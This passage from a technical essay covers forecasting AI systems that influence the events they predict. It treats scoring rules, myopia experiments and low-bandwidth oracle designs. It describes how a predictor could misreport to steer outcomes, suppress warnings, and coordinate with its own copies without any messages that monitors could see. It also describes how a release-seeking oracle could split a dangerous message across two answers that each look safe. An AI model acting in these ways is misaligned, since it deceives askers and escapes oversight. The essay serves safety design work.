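The square brackets contain the probabilities of a merger and of a collapse implied by the two answers together, so each total is the logarithmic penalty on the whole forecast. With honest answers of 60% and 50%, the penalty if a merger happens is 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609, which is −log 0.2.

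Other pairings don't reproduce a familiar score so neatly. Squared errors along the sequence, for example, add up to something other than the ordinary quadratic penalty. This doesn't rescue the asker. If the true probabilities are fixed, an honest answer gives the best expected score on every small question, so honest answers also give the best total. The total is then a proper scoring rule for the three-outcome forecast, whichever proper rules the asker used for the parts. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule for three outcomes can make the error arbitrarily small, and that covers every rule built in this way, as long as the answers add up to 100%. (The step from their theorem to split questions is an inference, though a short one.)

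The exponential rule shows how badly splitting a question can go wrong. With K = 20, the rule limits the error on a single yes-or-no question to one percentage point when L, the strength of influence, is 0.2. In the bank example, supervisors step in when the forecast leans towards collapse. If D is the collapse answer minus the merger answer, the true probability that the bank carries on is 0.6 + 0.115D, and a merger and a collapse each have a probability of 0.2 − 0.058D. L is again 0.2. The best answers are as follows.

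| Who answers, and how the asker scores | Answers: carry on / merge / collapse | True probabilities that follow |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor, total squared error | 61.1% / 14.6% / 24.3% | 61.1% / 19.4% / 19.4% |
| One predictor, total exponential score, K = 20 | 63.7% / 0% / 36.3% | 64.2% / 17.9% / 17.9% |
| Three predictors, squared error on own question | 60.4% / 17.9% / 21.4% | 60.4% / 19.8% / 19.8% |
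| Three predictors, exponential score on own question | 59.9% / 20.3% / 19.7% | 59.9% / 20.0% / 20.0% |

Under the total exponential score, the predictor reports that a merger is impossible when its true probability is about 18%. The rule's scoring curve is about 3,000 times as steep at 60% as at 20%. The predictor can therefore give two very inaccurate answers where the curve is shallow, losing little score, and gain many times that loss by making the bank slightly more likely to carry on. The symmetric exponential rule does much better in this example, with errors of roughly half a point. The size of the errors therefore depends on the rule and on how people respond. The theorem shows only that no rule does well against every response of a given strength.

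### A separate predictor for each question

The last two rows of the table show that the binary guarantee returns when the asker gives each question to a different predictor, scores each predictor only on its own question, and each predictor takes the other answers as given. The merger predictor, for example, treats the carry-on and collapse answers as fixed, so it faces an ordinary yes-or-no question. Changing its answer can change the true probability by at most L times as much, and the exponential rule limits its error to L/K.

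This argument again relies on the published theorem, and it assumes that the answers settle at a point where no predictor would change its own answer given the others. In the bank example they do, and the errors are about 0.3 points. Even the plain squared error improves, because the collapse predictor gains only from making its own event more certain, not from the higher chance that the bank carries on. In that row the three answers add up to 99.8%, a small inconsistency that the asker must accept or correct.

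Using separate predictors helps less with the sequence, because the merger question counts only if the bank does not carry on. If the merger predictor receives a squared-error penalty when the question counts and no penalty otherwise, it can improve its expected score by making the bank more likely to carry on. With the carry-on answer held at 60%, its best answer to the merger question is about 47% when the true figure is 50%. The lower answer suggests a collapse, which alarms the supervisors and makes the bank more likely to carry on. The exponential rule also shrinks this error, to less than a tenth of a percentage point here, but it helps less when the question is unlikely to count. The asker could remove the problem by waiting until the bank has stopped carrying on before asking what comes next, but a warning is less useful by then.

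### Influence that builds up over many answers

The bank example has only three questions. A deployed forecaster may answer thousands, and influence that is negligible on each one can be large in total.

Suppose a predictor answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with an accurate answer of 80%. Raising any one answer by ten percentage points raises the true probability of all 100 events by 0.02 points, so raising every answer by ten points raises every true probability by two points. A predictor that optimizes its total Brier score reports 90% on all 100 questions, and the true probabilities become 82%. Each answer is then wrong by eight points, the same error as on a single question with L = 0.2. If the predictor instead chose each answer to optimize only that answer's score, each would be wrong by about 0.06 points. An asker who measured influence one question at a time would find almost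 none and might conclude there was nothing to worry about.

A predictor's answers can also determine which questions it is asked next. Suppose an asker poses ten follow-up questions whenever the answer to "Is this bank hiding losses?" is above 25%, and each follow-up adds an expected Brier penalty of 0.15. If the true probability is 30%, answering 25% instead adds 0.0025 to the predictor's expected penalty on this question but avoids 1.5 in later penalties. The predictor therefore has an incentive to understate the risk, which conceals a warning from the asker. If the asker instead rewards each answer with one minus the penalty, each follow-up adds 0.85 to the predictor's expected reward, so a predictor that puts the risk at 20% does better by answering 26%. Adding a constant to each score wouldn't affect the predictor's incentives if the list of questions were fixed, but here it creates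 an incentive to overstate the risk instead of understating it.

Rubi and Johannes explain that a predictor that maximises total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total inaccuracy does best if people stop asking it questions. Either kind may sacrifice accuracy now to bring about the questions it scores well on.

One partial solution is to make a predictor's expected score zero on every later question. Hudson studies an asker who searches a large set of possible actions by halving it repeatedly, so that 1,024 actions take ten comparisons. The forecasts at each stage determine which comparison comes next. Hudson proves that predictors can still be honest under this procedure if at least two of them compete and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. When all of them are honest, the expected score is zero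 at every stage, whichever half the asker keeps, so no predictor gains by influencing which comparison comes next. The follow-up questions illustrate why the proof needs the constant in the score to be exactly zero.

### Myopia, and whether training produces it

An asker who has only one good model, rather than a set of independent predictors, can get the same protection if that model is myopic, meaning that it ignores how each answer affects its score on the other questions. A myopic predictor may still steer the event it is forecasting, but a binary scoring rule can limit this.

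Ordinary training may well make a predictor myopic, meaning that it chooses each answer without regard to its effect on other questions, because no training update depends on that effect. But scores on past events cannot confirm this. Answers can't change events that have already happened, so a predictor that would sacrifice one answer to improve ten others has no chance to do so. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the methods available when they wrote could neither guarantee myopia nor test for it.

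*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learner would make worse predictions now to make later targets easier to predict. Its very small prediction task had two random targets, both averaging zero, so the best honest prediction for each was zero. As a deliberate loophole, predicting more than 0.5 for one target made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Using the loophole added at least 0.25 to the squared error immediately and reduced error only later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used it.

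The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune models. It trains many learners side by side, and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the training settings. With large populations, the learners often exploited the loophole. Neither the error measure nor the training inside each learner had changed, but learners that happened to make their own future easier scored well, so the procedure copied them. This is direct evidence that picking the best scorer can bring back incentives that training left out, at least in a task designed to make this easy.

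A second test by Krueger and colleagues produced similar behavior without selection. A learner plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set its discount rate to zero, so it valued only the current round and should never have cooperated. With Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated in rounds when it was also receiving the bonus for having cooperated in the previous one. Its estimated reward for cooperating was therefore about as high as for defecting. In most of the runs, a developer would have been wrong to call the system myopic because its discount rate was zero.

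As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested in the future left the benefit to another learner. This brought the behaviour in both tests close to its level under ordinary training, although with small populations and frequent selection the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender. Population-based training there produced recommenders that were more accurate but also changed users' interests more, though the extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. If forecasters behave similarly, a weak model that passes a test for myopia is poor evidence about a stronger one. The analogous remedy for forecasting would be to rotate predictors between questions, so that a predictor whose answer shapes the next question doesn't answer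 that question.

Developers may also put foresight back on purpose. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an AI agent on the immediate reward for each step, so that training doesn't reward it for setting up a payoff several steps ahead. Such an agent might be too short-sighted to be useful, so an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later. The agent then shows only the foresight that the overseer recognises and approves. A forecaster trained this way, with an overseer who rewards answers that make later questions easier to answer, would no longer be myopic in the sense that the binary guarantee needs. Its steering would at least have to look good to the overseer, and *MONA* treats cheating within a single step as easier to fix than cheating across several steps.

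Testing a finished model is difficult because the relevant behaviour appears only when the model can gain from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking, for example, which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that steers might favour simple experiments with predictable results. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. The sign of steering is a consistent lean towards simple experiments. A difference between the two answers does not prove it, because an honest forecast also depends on whether people follow it. A test for myopia could use the same design, varying whether the answer determines the next question. Both tests would miss these problems in a model that did not believe the tester.

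### When the separate predictors are copies

Separate predictors protect the asker only if each one treats the others' answers as fixed. But the cheapest way to get three predictors is to run one model three times, and the copies tend to reason alike, so this condition may not hold.

In the bank example, all three copies would score slightly better if they misreported the way a single predictor scored on the total would. Their expected squared errors on the three questions would fall from 0.240, 0.160 and 0.160 with honest answers to about 0.238, 0.159 and 0.159. No copy can achieve this alone, but a copy might reason that the others will reach the same conclusion it does, and misreport on the assumption that they will too. An asker who monitored their communications would not detect this, because the copies exchange no messages.

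Whether a copy reasons like this depends on its decision theory, the method by which it evaluates its options. A causal reasoner considers only the effects of its own answer, so it holds the other copies' answers fixed. An evidential reasoner also considers what its answer indicates about theirs. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar distinction for single forecasts. If a predictor believes that its report is only evidence about the true probability, not a cause of it, causal reasoning leads to a fixed point and evidential reasoning leads to the best-scoring report. Rubi and Johannes argue that evidential reasoning can cancel the benefits of myopia, because a predictor may accept a worse score on one question as part of a pattern in which all its answers help one another. They hope that training favours causal reasoning, but a clever evidential reasoner would behave identically on the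 training data. The Q-learning result suggests that a system may act this way without any theory of its copies, since a correlation between past and present moves was enough in that case.

Using models from different developers should weaken the correlation, though by how much would have to be tested. Models trained on similar data may still give similar answers.

### Ten bits in two halves

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a case where the order of the questions matters more than the scoring rule. They limit their release-seeking predictor to a list of answers that the asker considers safe. Suppose the asker trusts any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. One predictor could supply the first five bits of the answer and another the remaining five, since 32 × 32 = 1,024.

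Each half is on the safe list, but the asker reads both, and checking the 32 short messages does not show that the 1,024 possible pairs are safe. If the asker can score the answers only after both arrive, each predictor can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both gain when it works. A single predictor whose reward covers several questions could do the same with a series of answers that are each harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each predictor's reward to end with its own answer.

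For the two-part question, Rubi and Johannes require the asker to check the first half, reward the first predictor and shut it down before asking the second question. The first predictor then has nothing to gain from how its half combines with the next one. This also helps prevent copies from cooperating, because Rubi and Johannes think a predictor's answers are especially likely to cooperate when it expects more questions before the first one resolves.

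The condition restricts how the asker can divide the question. If the 1,024 answers are designs numbered in no particular order, the first five bits of the best design's number mean nothing on their own, so the asker cannot check them. But if the asker can sort the designs into 32 families and test which family works best, the first half of the question has an answer that can be checked. Forecasts add a delay because the asker can check them only once the event has happened or failed to happen. An asker with ten one-year questions about ten banks would need ten years to check each answer before asking the next question, and by then the banks in the later questions would have changed considerably.

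## What separate answers leave out

A deposit insurer asks a forecaster how likely each of ten banks is to fail this year, and the forecaster honestly answers 10% for each. Each answer is a marginal probability, the probability of one event regardless of what happens to the others. How much money the insurer should hold depends on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of failures and survivals. The ten answers determine little of that distribution.

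### Ten banks at 10% each

All four rows of this table fit the insurer's ten answers.

| How the failures are related | At least one fails | Four or more fail | All ten fail | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 100% | 0% | 0% | $1 billion |
| Independent | 65% | 1.3% | 1 in 10 billion | $3 billion |
| More likely in a recession | 46% | 9.1% | about 1 in 4,000 | $7 billion |
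| All or none | 10% | 10% | 10% | $10 billion |

In the first row, exactly one bank fails each year. In the third row, there is a 10% chance of a recession, and each bank has a 55% chance of failing in a recession and a 5% chance otherwise. The last column is calculated for failures that cost $1 billion each and an insurer that accepts a 2% risk of running out of money. The expected number of failures is one in every row, so an insurer that looked only at averages would see no difference between the rows.

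The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived the limits that marginal probabilities place on combinations of events. For two events A and B,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does. The chance that at least one of several events happens lies between the largest of their probabilities and their sum, or 100% if the sum is larger. For the ten banks, the range runs from 10% (the last row of the table) to 100% (the first row).

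Sometimes the bounds are enough. If each of the ten banks had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be at most 1%. An insurer willing to accept that risk would not need to ask about correlations.

In other cases, a modest correlation reverses the decision. Suppose an operator screens for attacks with a software filter that misses 10% of them, and can afford one more safeguard. A second filter also misses 10%, while a team of human reviewers misses 20%. If every safeguard fails independently, adding the second filter is better, because the two filters together miss 1% of attacks while the first filter and the reviewers miss 2%. But two filters built from similar data may miss the same attacks. If the second filter misses 30% of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 3%, and the operator should choose the reviewers, even though they miss more attacks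 on their own. The reviewers become the better choice once the second filter misses more than 20% of the attacks that get past the first, which is a correlation of only about 0.11.

### How many numbers a full answer takes

Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 100%, so a full joint forecast needs 1,023 numbers, while giving the separate probability of each event needs only ten. Each additional event doubles the number of combinations, so a joint forecast of twenty events needs more than a million numbers.

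A natural compromise is to also ask how likely each pair of events is to happen together. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the forecaster gives 55 probabilities in all, and twenty events require 210. The pair probabilities help a good deal, but they don't fully determine the joint distribution. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of failing, and each pair has a 1% chance of failing together, as it would under independence. The chance of at least one failure could still be anywhere from 55% to 91%. The chance of four or more failures could be as high as 7.5%, compared with 1.3% if all ten banks were fully independent.

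An extreme case shows the gap. Suppose there is a 90% chance that exactly one of ten banks fails, with each equally likely to be the one, a 1% chance that all ten fail, and a 9% chance that none do. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and each pair has a 1% chance of failing together. Someone who checked all 55 of these probabilities would think the banks were independent and put the chance of all ten failing at one in ten billion, when it is one in a hundred.

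### Choosing which extra questions to ask

A question about two events can be direct ("Will banks A and B both fail?") or conditional ("If A fails, how likely is B to fail?"). Multiplying the conditional answer by the probability that A fails gives the direct answer. The conditional question may be easier to think about, but the asker can score the answer only when A fails, which happens about one year in ten.

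Asking for the probability that both banks fail is better than asking for the correlation itself. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a scoring function can elicit averages and covariances together, but that none can elicit a variance alone. The joint probability doesn't have this problem, because both banks failing is an ordinary event.

Conditional questions can also build up the whole joint distribution. The asker starts with the first bank, then asks about the second in each of the two cases for the first, then about the third in each of the four cases for the first two, and so on. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 numbers, which is 1,023 again. The asker can reduce that number by leaving out conditions that don't change the probability. A Bayesian network shows which conditions to keep by drawing arrows between events. The asker then needs a probability for each event only under each combination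 of outcomes for the events whose arrows point to it.

In the recession example, arrows run from the recession to each of the ten banks. The asker needs one probability for the recession and two for each bank, or 21 numbers, where a full joint forecast for the eleven events would need 2,047. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that people often struggle to state probabilities but can say quickly and confidently which events are independent of each other once a third is known. If that is right, an asker can get the diagram from human experts and the numbers from the predictor. (Forecasting tournaments have tried a related format, trees of conditional questions.)

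This method goes wrong when the diagram leaves out a link between banks. If bank A has lent heavily to bank B, B's failure can bring down A without any recession, but a diagram with no arrow between them rules this out. The asker can test for the missing arrow by also asking, "If B fails and there is no recession, how likely is A to fail?" An answer well above 5% means the diagram is incomplete. But the asker has to suspect a link before testing for it, and ten banks form 45 pairs that could be linked.

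### A market in every combination

Another approach lets people who know about a correlation volunteer it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Most markets cover one event each. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes a single market that covers every combination of a set of events. Its software always offers to trade, so people don't have to find someone who wants the other side of an obscure bet.

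The software keeps a complete joint distribution, and anyone may change it. If a trader changes the probability of some combination from r to r′, and that combination then occurs, the trader receives

b log(r′/r),

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. A negative result is a payment to the market. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the improvement over the previous forecast, so a trader who cannot influence the outcome does best by moving the distribution to what they believe. The rule has the name logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

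The same rule can also set contract prices. If traders have bought q contracts on a combination, its price is exp(q/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the combinations. Buying contracts on one combination raises its price and lowers all the others by the same proportion.

An example with two banks, A and B, shows how the effect of a single trade spreads. The market starts with each bank at a 10% chance of failing and the two failures independent. A trader who knows about the loan between the banks thinks B has a 50% chance of failing if A fails, and bets accordingly.

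| Combination | Before the trade | After the trade | Trader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 5% | gains 1.61b |
| Only A fails | 9% | 5% | loses 0.59b |
| Only B fails | 9% | 9% | nothing |
| Neither fails | 81% | 81% | nothing |

The probability that A fails is still 10%. The probability that B fails has risen from 10% to 14%, and the probability that A fails if B does has risen from 10% to 36%, though nobody traded on either. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, only under the logarithmic rule does a bet on what happens if an event occurs leave the probability of that event unchanged. This is useful because the trader may know a lot about the loan and nothing about A's finances.

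The sponsor's subsidy is surprisingly small. If all 1,024 combinations of outcomes for ten banks start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b log 1,024, or about 6.9b. The sponsor could lose the same amount on ten separate markets with the same b, each starting at 50%. More generally, Hanson shows that for a given b, the expected cost of covering all the combinations is never higher than that of covering the individual events, because the entropy of a joint distribution never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its marginals.

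### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The price formula becomes hard to compute as events are added, because it sums one term for every combination. A computer can instantly add the 1,024 terms for ten yes-or-no events. But markets that list every combination can handle only about 20 such events when they are related, according to *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012). A market on which party wins each of the fifty American states would have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion.

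A cleverer method of adding up would not help in general. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, prove that computing LMSR prices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof shows how to use market prices to count. Take N events and a list of k conditions, each joining two events, such as "bank 1 fails or bank 2 survives". For each condition, a trader buys enough contracts to multiply the weight of every combination that meets it by 2^N. A combination that meets all k conditions ends up with a weight of 2^(kN), and any other has at most 2^((k−1)N). This gap is large enough, given the number of combinations, that dividing the total weight by 2^(kN) and rounding down gives the number that meet every condition. The total weight follows from the prices, so anyone who could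 compute prices quickly could also do this kind of counting quickly, and it was already known to be #P-hard.

Prices remain hard to compute even if traders can bet only on pairs of events, because every contract in the proof involves only two events. In *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers*, Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this difficulty extends beyond the logarithmic rule to one whose maximum loss does not grow with the number of outcomes. They also give an approximation that gets close to the true prices with high probability, but it requires knowing which combinations traders have bought most heavily. They show how to find these quickly for bets on whether a single number, such as a share price, falls within a given range.

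These are worst-case results, and a market with a simple structure can avoid them. Sun and colleagues store the joint distribution as a Bayesian network and pass each trade's effects from one small group of linked events to the next. The computing time then grows manageably with the number of events as long as the groups stay small. However, a trade can link events in a way the network cannot represent. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) identifies which bets preserve the network's structure. In a knockout tournament, these include a bet that a team wins a given match, and a bet on two matches where the winner of one plays in the other. A bet that combines matches from separate branches of the draw may not preserve it. The network thus limits which correlations traders can report, and it may exclude those its designers overlooked,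 which would be the most useful for them to learn.

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, settle for pairs. Their software stores one number for each event and one for each pair, learns them from trades, and moves towards the best approximation that such a model allows. Fitted to the ten banks in which every pair looks independent, a model of this kind would treat all ten as independent and miss the 1% chance of total collapse. Learning the correlations also costs money, since informed traders profit from each pair that the software still prices wrongly. Rana and colleagues show that in the worst case this loss must grow with the square of the number of events. (Hanson's lower figure is for one pool of stakes shared by all the combinations, while their design offers stakes of the same size on each combination separately.)

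Cruder methods do worse. If two banks each had a 10% chance of failing, software that multiplied the separate prices would sell a bet that both will fail for one cent. If the banks always fail together, the bet is worth ten cents, and traders could keep buying it because the software would never adjust for the correlation in response to their purchases. On Kalshi, an American prediction exchange, dealers quote a price for each combination on request. Rana and colleagues collected 33 quotes for bets that joined a basketball result to a tennis result, which should be close to independent. All 33 were higher than the product of the two separate prices. Thirteen were also higher than the cheaper of the two, which breaks the Fréchet upper limit, so a buyer would have done better to buy the cheaper part alone. The sample is small and a dealer's quote includes a profit margin, so these prices are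 poor evidence of what the dealers believed, but anyone who read them as probabilities would have been badly misled.

Separate markets can also conflict when their events are logically connected. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) examines pairs of markets, such as who wins and the winning margin, where some combinations of outcomes are impossible. It treats these dependencies as a source of arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. An AI forecaster that answers each question separately can contradict itself in the same way, and the asker can use the Fréchet limits to catch some contradictions before any outcome is known.

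### Correlations that nobody scores

A predictor that answers only the ten separate questions does not score better for knowing how the failures are related. Its expected total Brier penalty is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 in every row of the first table. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally that scores for single variables cannot distinguish between forecasts that differ only in the dependence between variables.

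For a predictor with no influence, this only means missing information, but one with influence could change the correlations without worsening its score, and might do so as a by-product of improving it. Suppose that either of two sets of forecasts would be accurate if published. If the predictor publishes 10% for each of the ten banks, they keep their varied investments and fail independently. If it publishes 9%, they all move into the same bonds, which makes each bank slightly safer but means that all ten fail together or not at all. The predictor does better by publishing 9%, because its total penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.819. Every answer is still accurate, but the chance that all ten banks fail has risen from one in ten billion to 9%. The scoring rules that keep yes-or-no answers close to the truth don't prevent this, because they only limit errors and these answers contain none.

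Asking for the whole joint distribution brings the correlations into the score, but it turns ten yes-or-no questions into one question with 1,024 outcomes, and the guarantee that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for two outcomes no longer applies. The joint question also rewards correlation directly. With each bank at 10%, the expected logarithmic penalty on an accurate joint forecast is 3.25 if the banks fail independently and only 0.33 if they all fail together. With ten separate questions, the predictor was indifferent between these two cases. The incentive Hudson describes, to make the world more predictable, becomes an incentive to make the banks fail or survive together. A predictor trained to ignore its influence has neither incentive, so the only objections to asking it the joint question are practical.

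One practical objection is that joint forecasts are hard to score. If 3% of attacks get past both software filters, a forecaster who wrongly treats the filters as independent has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.650, while one who gets the correlation right has 0.632. With only a few dozen attacks, noise can easily hide that difference of under 3%, even though the two forecasts would lead the operator to buy different safeguards. Pic and colleagues report a similar weakness in the energy score, a standard score for joint forecasts of several quantities. It is more sensitive to errors in the averages than to errors in the dependence, and it becomes less able to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones as the number of quantities grows. The variogram score, which uses differences between pairs of quantities, is better at detecting dependence but cannot detect that a forecast is too high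 by the same amount everywhere. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) tested such scores on samples of realistic size and found that they generally failed to detect some basic forecasting errors.

The person asking can avoid much of this by asking only about the combination that the decision depends on. The insurer with a $3 billion fund needs to know whether four or more banks will fail, and the operator needs to know how often both filters miss the same attack. Each is a yes-or-no question answered with a single number, so the binary guarantee applies if the predictor is myopic.

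If one predictor answers every question and is judged on its total score, the extra question also raises the penalty for making the banks fail together, though perhaps not by enough to deter it. In the example with the bonds, adding "Will four or more banks fail?" brings the total penalty to 0.913 if the banks are independent and 0.901 if they fail together, so the predictor still prefers that they fail together. Counting the extra question twice raises the totals to 0.925 and 0.983, and the predictor then prefers independent banks. To choose that weight, an insurer would already have to know how the banks would respond to the forecasts.

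## Short answers and broad categories

An insurer that asks only "Will four or more of the ten banks fail?" merges 1,024 possible outcomes into two. The forecaster can still answer with any probability, such as 9% or 37%. Alternatively, the insurer could keep all 1,024 outcomes separate and accept only the answers "low", "medium" and "high".

Merging outcomes and limiting answers both make a question coarser, but they have different effects. Merging outcomes can turn a question with many outcomes into a yes-or-no question, for which a suitable scoring rule can keep the prediction close to the truth. However, the scoring then ignores differences within a merged category. If the asker combines "carries on" with "merges", the predictor's score doesn't depend on which of the two happens. Limiting the answers restricts what the predictor can communicate, and one proposed design for a safe oracle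 relies on this.

### A list of answers judged safe in advance

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a low-bandwidth oracle. It is meant for the release-seeking predictor that they assume, and it has four steps:

1. The asker writes a list of permitted answers and leaves out any that might lead someone to release the predictor. One way to do this is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.
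2. The predictor chooses one answer from the list and can send nothing else.
3. The asker acts on the answer and waits to see what happens.
4. The asker rewards the predictor for that one answer, and the episode ends. Nothing that happens later affects the reward.

For example, the predictor might be given a list of 32 companies and asked whose shares will do best next week. The reward runs from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. The design can also handle questions with no obvious right answer. To find the most promising research project, the asker funds the predictor's choice and another project picked at random, then bases the reward on how much better the predictor's choice turns out. In the most extreme version, the predictor answers a single question with "yes" or "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get it released.

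The capacity of an answer is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, measured in bits.

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Low, medium or high | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of seven categories | 7 | 2.8 |
| Whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.7 |
| Percentage with four decimal places | about 1 million | 19.9 |
| Explanation of 500 words | too many to list | about 3,000 |

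The last figure assumes that ordinary English carries about one bit per character. A person can check in an afternoon whether any of the 101 percentages could do harm, but there are too many possible pages of text to check them all.

Rounding can remove some of this capacity with almost no loss of accuracy. If software rounds a percentage from four decimal places to a whole number, it removes two thirds of the bits. For an event that the forecast does not influence, this adds at most 0.000025 to an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty. The bit count is correct only if nothing else about the answer varies. A predictor that can choose to reply in any one of 32 seconds can send five extra bits, so the software should also release every answer at a fixed time.

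### When naming an answer makes it likely

People read the oracle's answer, so it can still change the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where it makes no difference whether anyone knows the answer, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving". For these questions, the same answer has the highest expected reward whether the predictor stays silent or answers. The low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as one that predicts as if nobody will read its answer.

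Suppose an asker wants to know which of three banks will fail this year and rewards the predictor if the bank it names fails. If it names none, the chances of failure are 6% for bank A, 3% for B and 1% for C. A and B have insured deposits, so naming either one only doubles that bank's risk. C's depositors have no insurance, and naming C causes a run that raises its risk to 60%. A predictor that maximizes its expected reward therefore names C, even though C would be the safest of the three if no bank were named. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions to ask are those like this one, where the predictor can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

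Their condition keeps the AI's influence from changing which answer is chosen, but it doesn't limit the harm that answer can do. If naming bank A raised its risk of failure from 6% to 70%, the question would pass the test, because A would be the top answer either way, but the answer would probably destroy the bank. To apply the test, the asker also has to know how people would react to each possible answer, which is easier with two answers than with 101.

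Even a yes-or-no answer can have a very large effect on the outcome. Suppose the newspaper in the earlier bank-run example prints only "yes" or "no", and readers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. "No" would be right 91.9% of the time and "yes" 94.6%, so a predictor rewarded for being right would answer "yes" and almost certainly cause the run. With a full range of probabilities available, it could instead have published an accurate forecast of 10%.

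Limiting the capacity of an answer restricts how many futures the predictor can choose between, but not how different those futures are. The difference depends on what people do with each answer. A one-bit answer is fairly harmless if "yes" only prompts an official to look at a bank's accounts, but it gives the predictor a great deal of power if "yes" automatically closes the bank.

### What a short answer reveals about a belief

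Even an honest short answer leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. The theory of elicitation studies which properties of a belief, such as the average or the most likely outcome, a scoring rule can draw out. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) defines a score as eliciting a property if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the property's true value. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) traces the general question of which properties a score can elicit to work by Osband in 1985 and by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008. It also explains why someone might ask for less than a full forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could ask for the whole probability distribution of tomorrow's rainfall, but could also just ask whether to carry one.

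A yes-or-no answer can reveal which side of a threshold the forecaster's probability lies on. Let the threshold be c. The asker pays 1 − c for "yes" if the event happens, charges c for "yes" if it does not, and pays nothing for "no". A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects "yes" to earn

q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = q − c,

so "yes" is the better answer exactly when q is above c. With a threshold of 20%, forecasters who believe 21% and 99% both say "yes", and the asker cannot tell them apart.

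Some simple questions have no honest scoring rule. Suppose the asker wants to know whether the forecaster is unsure, meaning its probability is between 40% and 60%. The honest answer is "no" at 20% and at 80%, and "yes" at 50%. But the expected score for any answer is linear in the forecaster's probability, so its value at 50% is the average of its values at 20% and 80%. If "no" scores better than "yes" at both of those points, it also scores better at 50%. An honest scoring rule therefore requires the probabilities that share an answer to form a single unbroken range.

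An asker can avoid this problem by scoring the answer against two independent outcomes. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that this method can reveal whether a forecaster's variance is high or low. In the example, the asker could pay 0.52 for "unsure" if the two outcomes differ and charge 0.48 if they match. The forecaster then expects to gain from saying "unsure" only if the probability that the outcomes differ, 2q(1 − q), is above 0.48, which happens when q is between 40% and 60%. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction of patients a drug helps. Testing one patient lets the regulator reward an honest estimate of the average, and testing two also lets it reward an honest statement of the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to do the same for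 the median.

With three or more outcomes, the choice of categories is more restricted. A forecaster rewarded for naming the outcome that happens will name the one it thinks most likely. The asker can add the answer "none of them is above 50%" by giving it half the reward, whatever happens. But the asker cannot simply ask "Is any outcome above 50%?" The correct answer is "yes" for forecasts of 60/20/20 and 20/60/20 but "no" for their average, 40/40/20, so the straight-line argument rules this question out too.

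Unbroken regions are necessary but not always sufficient. The regions must also form a power diagram, in which each answer has a point and a weight and covers the beliefs closest to its point after adjusting for the weight. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives an example with forecasts of sun, rain or snow. Grouping the forecasts by their most likely weather produces a power diagram, but another division into straight-edged regions does not, so no payment scheme makes honest answers optimal for it.

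### Sharp thresholds

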